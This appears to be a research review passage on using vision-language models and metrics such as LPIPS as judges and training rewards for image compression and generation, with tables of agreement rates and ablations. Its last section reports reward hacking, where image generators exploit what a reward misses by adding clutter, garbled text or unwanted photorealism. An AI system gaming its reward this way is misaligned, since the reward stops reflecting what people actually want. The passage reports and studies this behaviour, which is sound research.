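Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VLIC*, used a combination of verdicts to train an image compressor. Their system turns an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it with some randomness, so one code can produce different pictures. They label a pair of reconstructions in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sees the original and both reconstructions, and rates from −5 to 5 which one is closer to the original.
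2. It rates them again in the opposite order. The two ratings, added together for each reconstruction, give one vote.
3. The researchers repeat this with two more random seeds and add up the three votes.
4. They keep the pair only if LPIPS, a small network that predicts how similar two images look to people, picks the same winner.

Steps 1 to 3 use six requests to one judge to reduce its random variation and position bias. Step 4 can remove errors that Gemini makes every time, provided LPIPS doesn't make them too.

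On the researchers' own set of compressed images, Gemini agreed with people on 83.8% of pairs, and LPIPS agreed with them on 92.3%. If their errors were independent, the two would pick the same winner in 79% of pairs, and that winner would be right 98% of the time. But if Gemini also made every error that LPIPS makes, they would pick the same winner in 92% of pairs and be right in 92% of those, no better than LPIPS alone.

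The next table shows the results when the researchers left out parts of the method. FD-DINO and FID compare the reconstructions as a group with real images, and PSNR measures accuracy pixel by pixel. Lower scores are better on every metric except PSNR, where higher is better.

| Training | FD-DINO | FID | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.83 | 2.31 | 0.278 | 21.68 |
| Without the LPIPS check | 67.68 | 2.10 | 0.280 | 21.29 |
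| Without repeated requests | 68.36 | 2.15 | 0.280 | 21.53 |
| No preference training | 82.31 | 2.40 | 0.300 | 21.27 |

Preference training made by far the largest difference to FD-DINO, which Sargent and colleagues consider a better guide to human judgement than FID. Repeating the requests improved three of the four measures slightly. Adding the LPIPS check improved PSNR and the LPIPS score, though the LPIPS score is hardly an independent test of that check, and made FD-DINO and FID slightly worse. These results give only weak support to the claim in *VLIC* that combining the two judges is better than using either alone.

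There is slightly better evidence that Gemini adds something to LPIPS. When people compared images from different compressors, those trained with both earned higher Elo ratings than those trained with LPIPS alone, at 858 against 838 for strong compression and 1112 against 1103 for weaker compression. Those gaps correspond to winning about 53% and 51% of direct comparisons.

Sargent and colleagues also varied the number of random seeds. With more seeds, Gemini's agreement with people rose at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if some of its errors recur in every answer.

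### When several judges accept the same kind of mistake

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides direct evidence of a weakness that image judges share. For each of 398 prompts, InternVL3.5-8B picked the best of 16 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a version of that generator trained with reinforcement learning produced one picture for comparison. People marked each picture correct or wrong, and the table shows how many of the wrong ones each automatic judge accepted.

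| Judge | Wrong picks accepted | Wrong pictures from the trained generator accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% |
| Object detector with rules | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and the detector together | 11.0% | 7.3% |

All three vision-language judges were much more lenient towards the wrong picks. A vision-language model had ranked each pick above 15 other pictures, so its faults tended to be ones that such models miss. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both contain a Qwen3 language model, but Idefics3, which comes from another family, made the same kind of mistake. The larger Qwen model was lenient too, and a second check with a new draw of pictures gave the same pattern.

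The judges may have accepted different pictures, despite their similar rates. But a majority vote of the three wouldn't solve the problem even if their errors on individual pictures were independent. It would still accept about 26% of the wrong picks, compared with 8% of the trained generator's wrong pictures.

Requiring both Qwen3-VL-8B and the detector to accept a picture removed most of the false passes, but it introduced the detector's bias against the picks. The detector accepted 89.7% of the trained generator's correct pictures but only 78.9% of the correct picks. People judged the picks correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the trained generator's pictures. Under the combined rule, this gap was 10.1 points, almost the same as with the detector alone (10.8). With Qwen3-VL-8B alone, the picks were ahead by 0.5 points.

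Averaging the two judges' results would have given a gap of 5.2 points, which is close to the human figure, but only by luck. In the second check, the same average gives a gap of 3.4 points, while the human figure is 6.5.

### Panels as training rewards

Several 2026 systems train image generators on more than one reward, but these rewards don't form a panel if each measures something different. *WeLM-Image* (2026), for example, uses four vision-language models to assess fit to the prompt, beauty, rendered text and natural appearance, so its design can't show whether several judges of the same attribute are better than one. A direct test would train two copies of the same generator, one with a single judge asked three times and the other with three judges asked once each, and have people compare the pictures.

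Combining rewards for different qualities addresses another problem. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each reward covers only part of what makes a picture good, and a generator can exploit what that reward leaves out. Adding a reward can fix one such problem but create another. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), training on human preferences alone led to generic embellishment and sometimes missed things the prompt asked for. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the prompt brought those things back, but it could also encourage the generator to clutter pictures with extra objects that made the requested ideas easier to recognise.

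The researchers then examined 205 failures of their best model from the first stage of training, which had combined several rewards. They found two recurring exploits: garbled or unrequested text, and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. They had to add detectors for these two faults.
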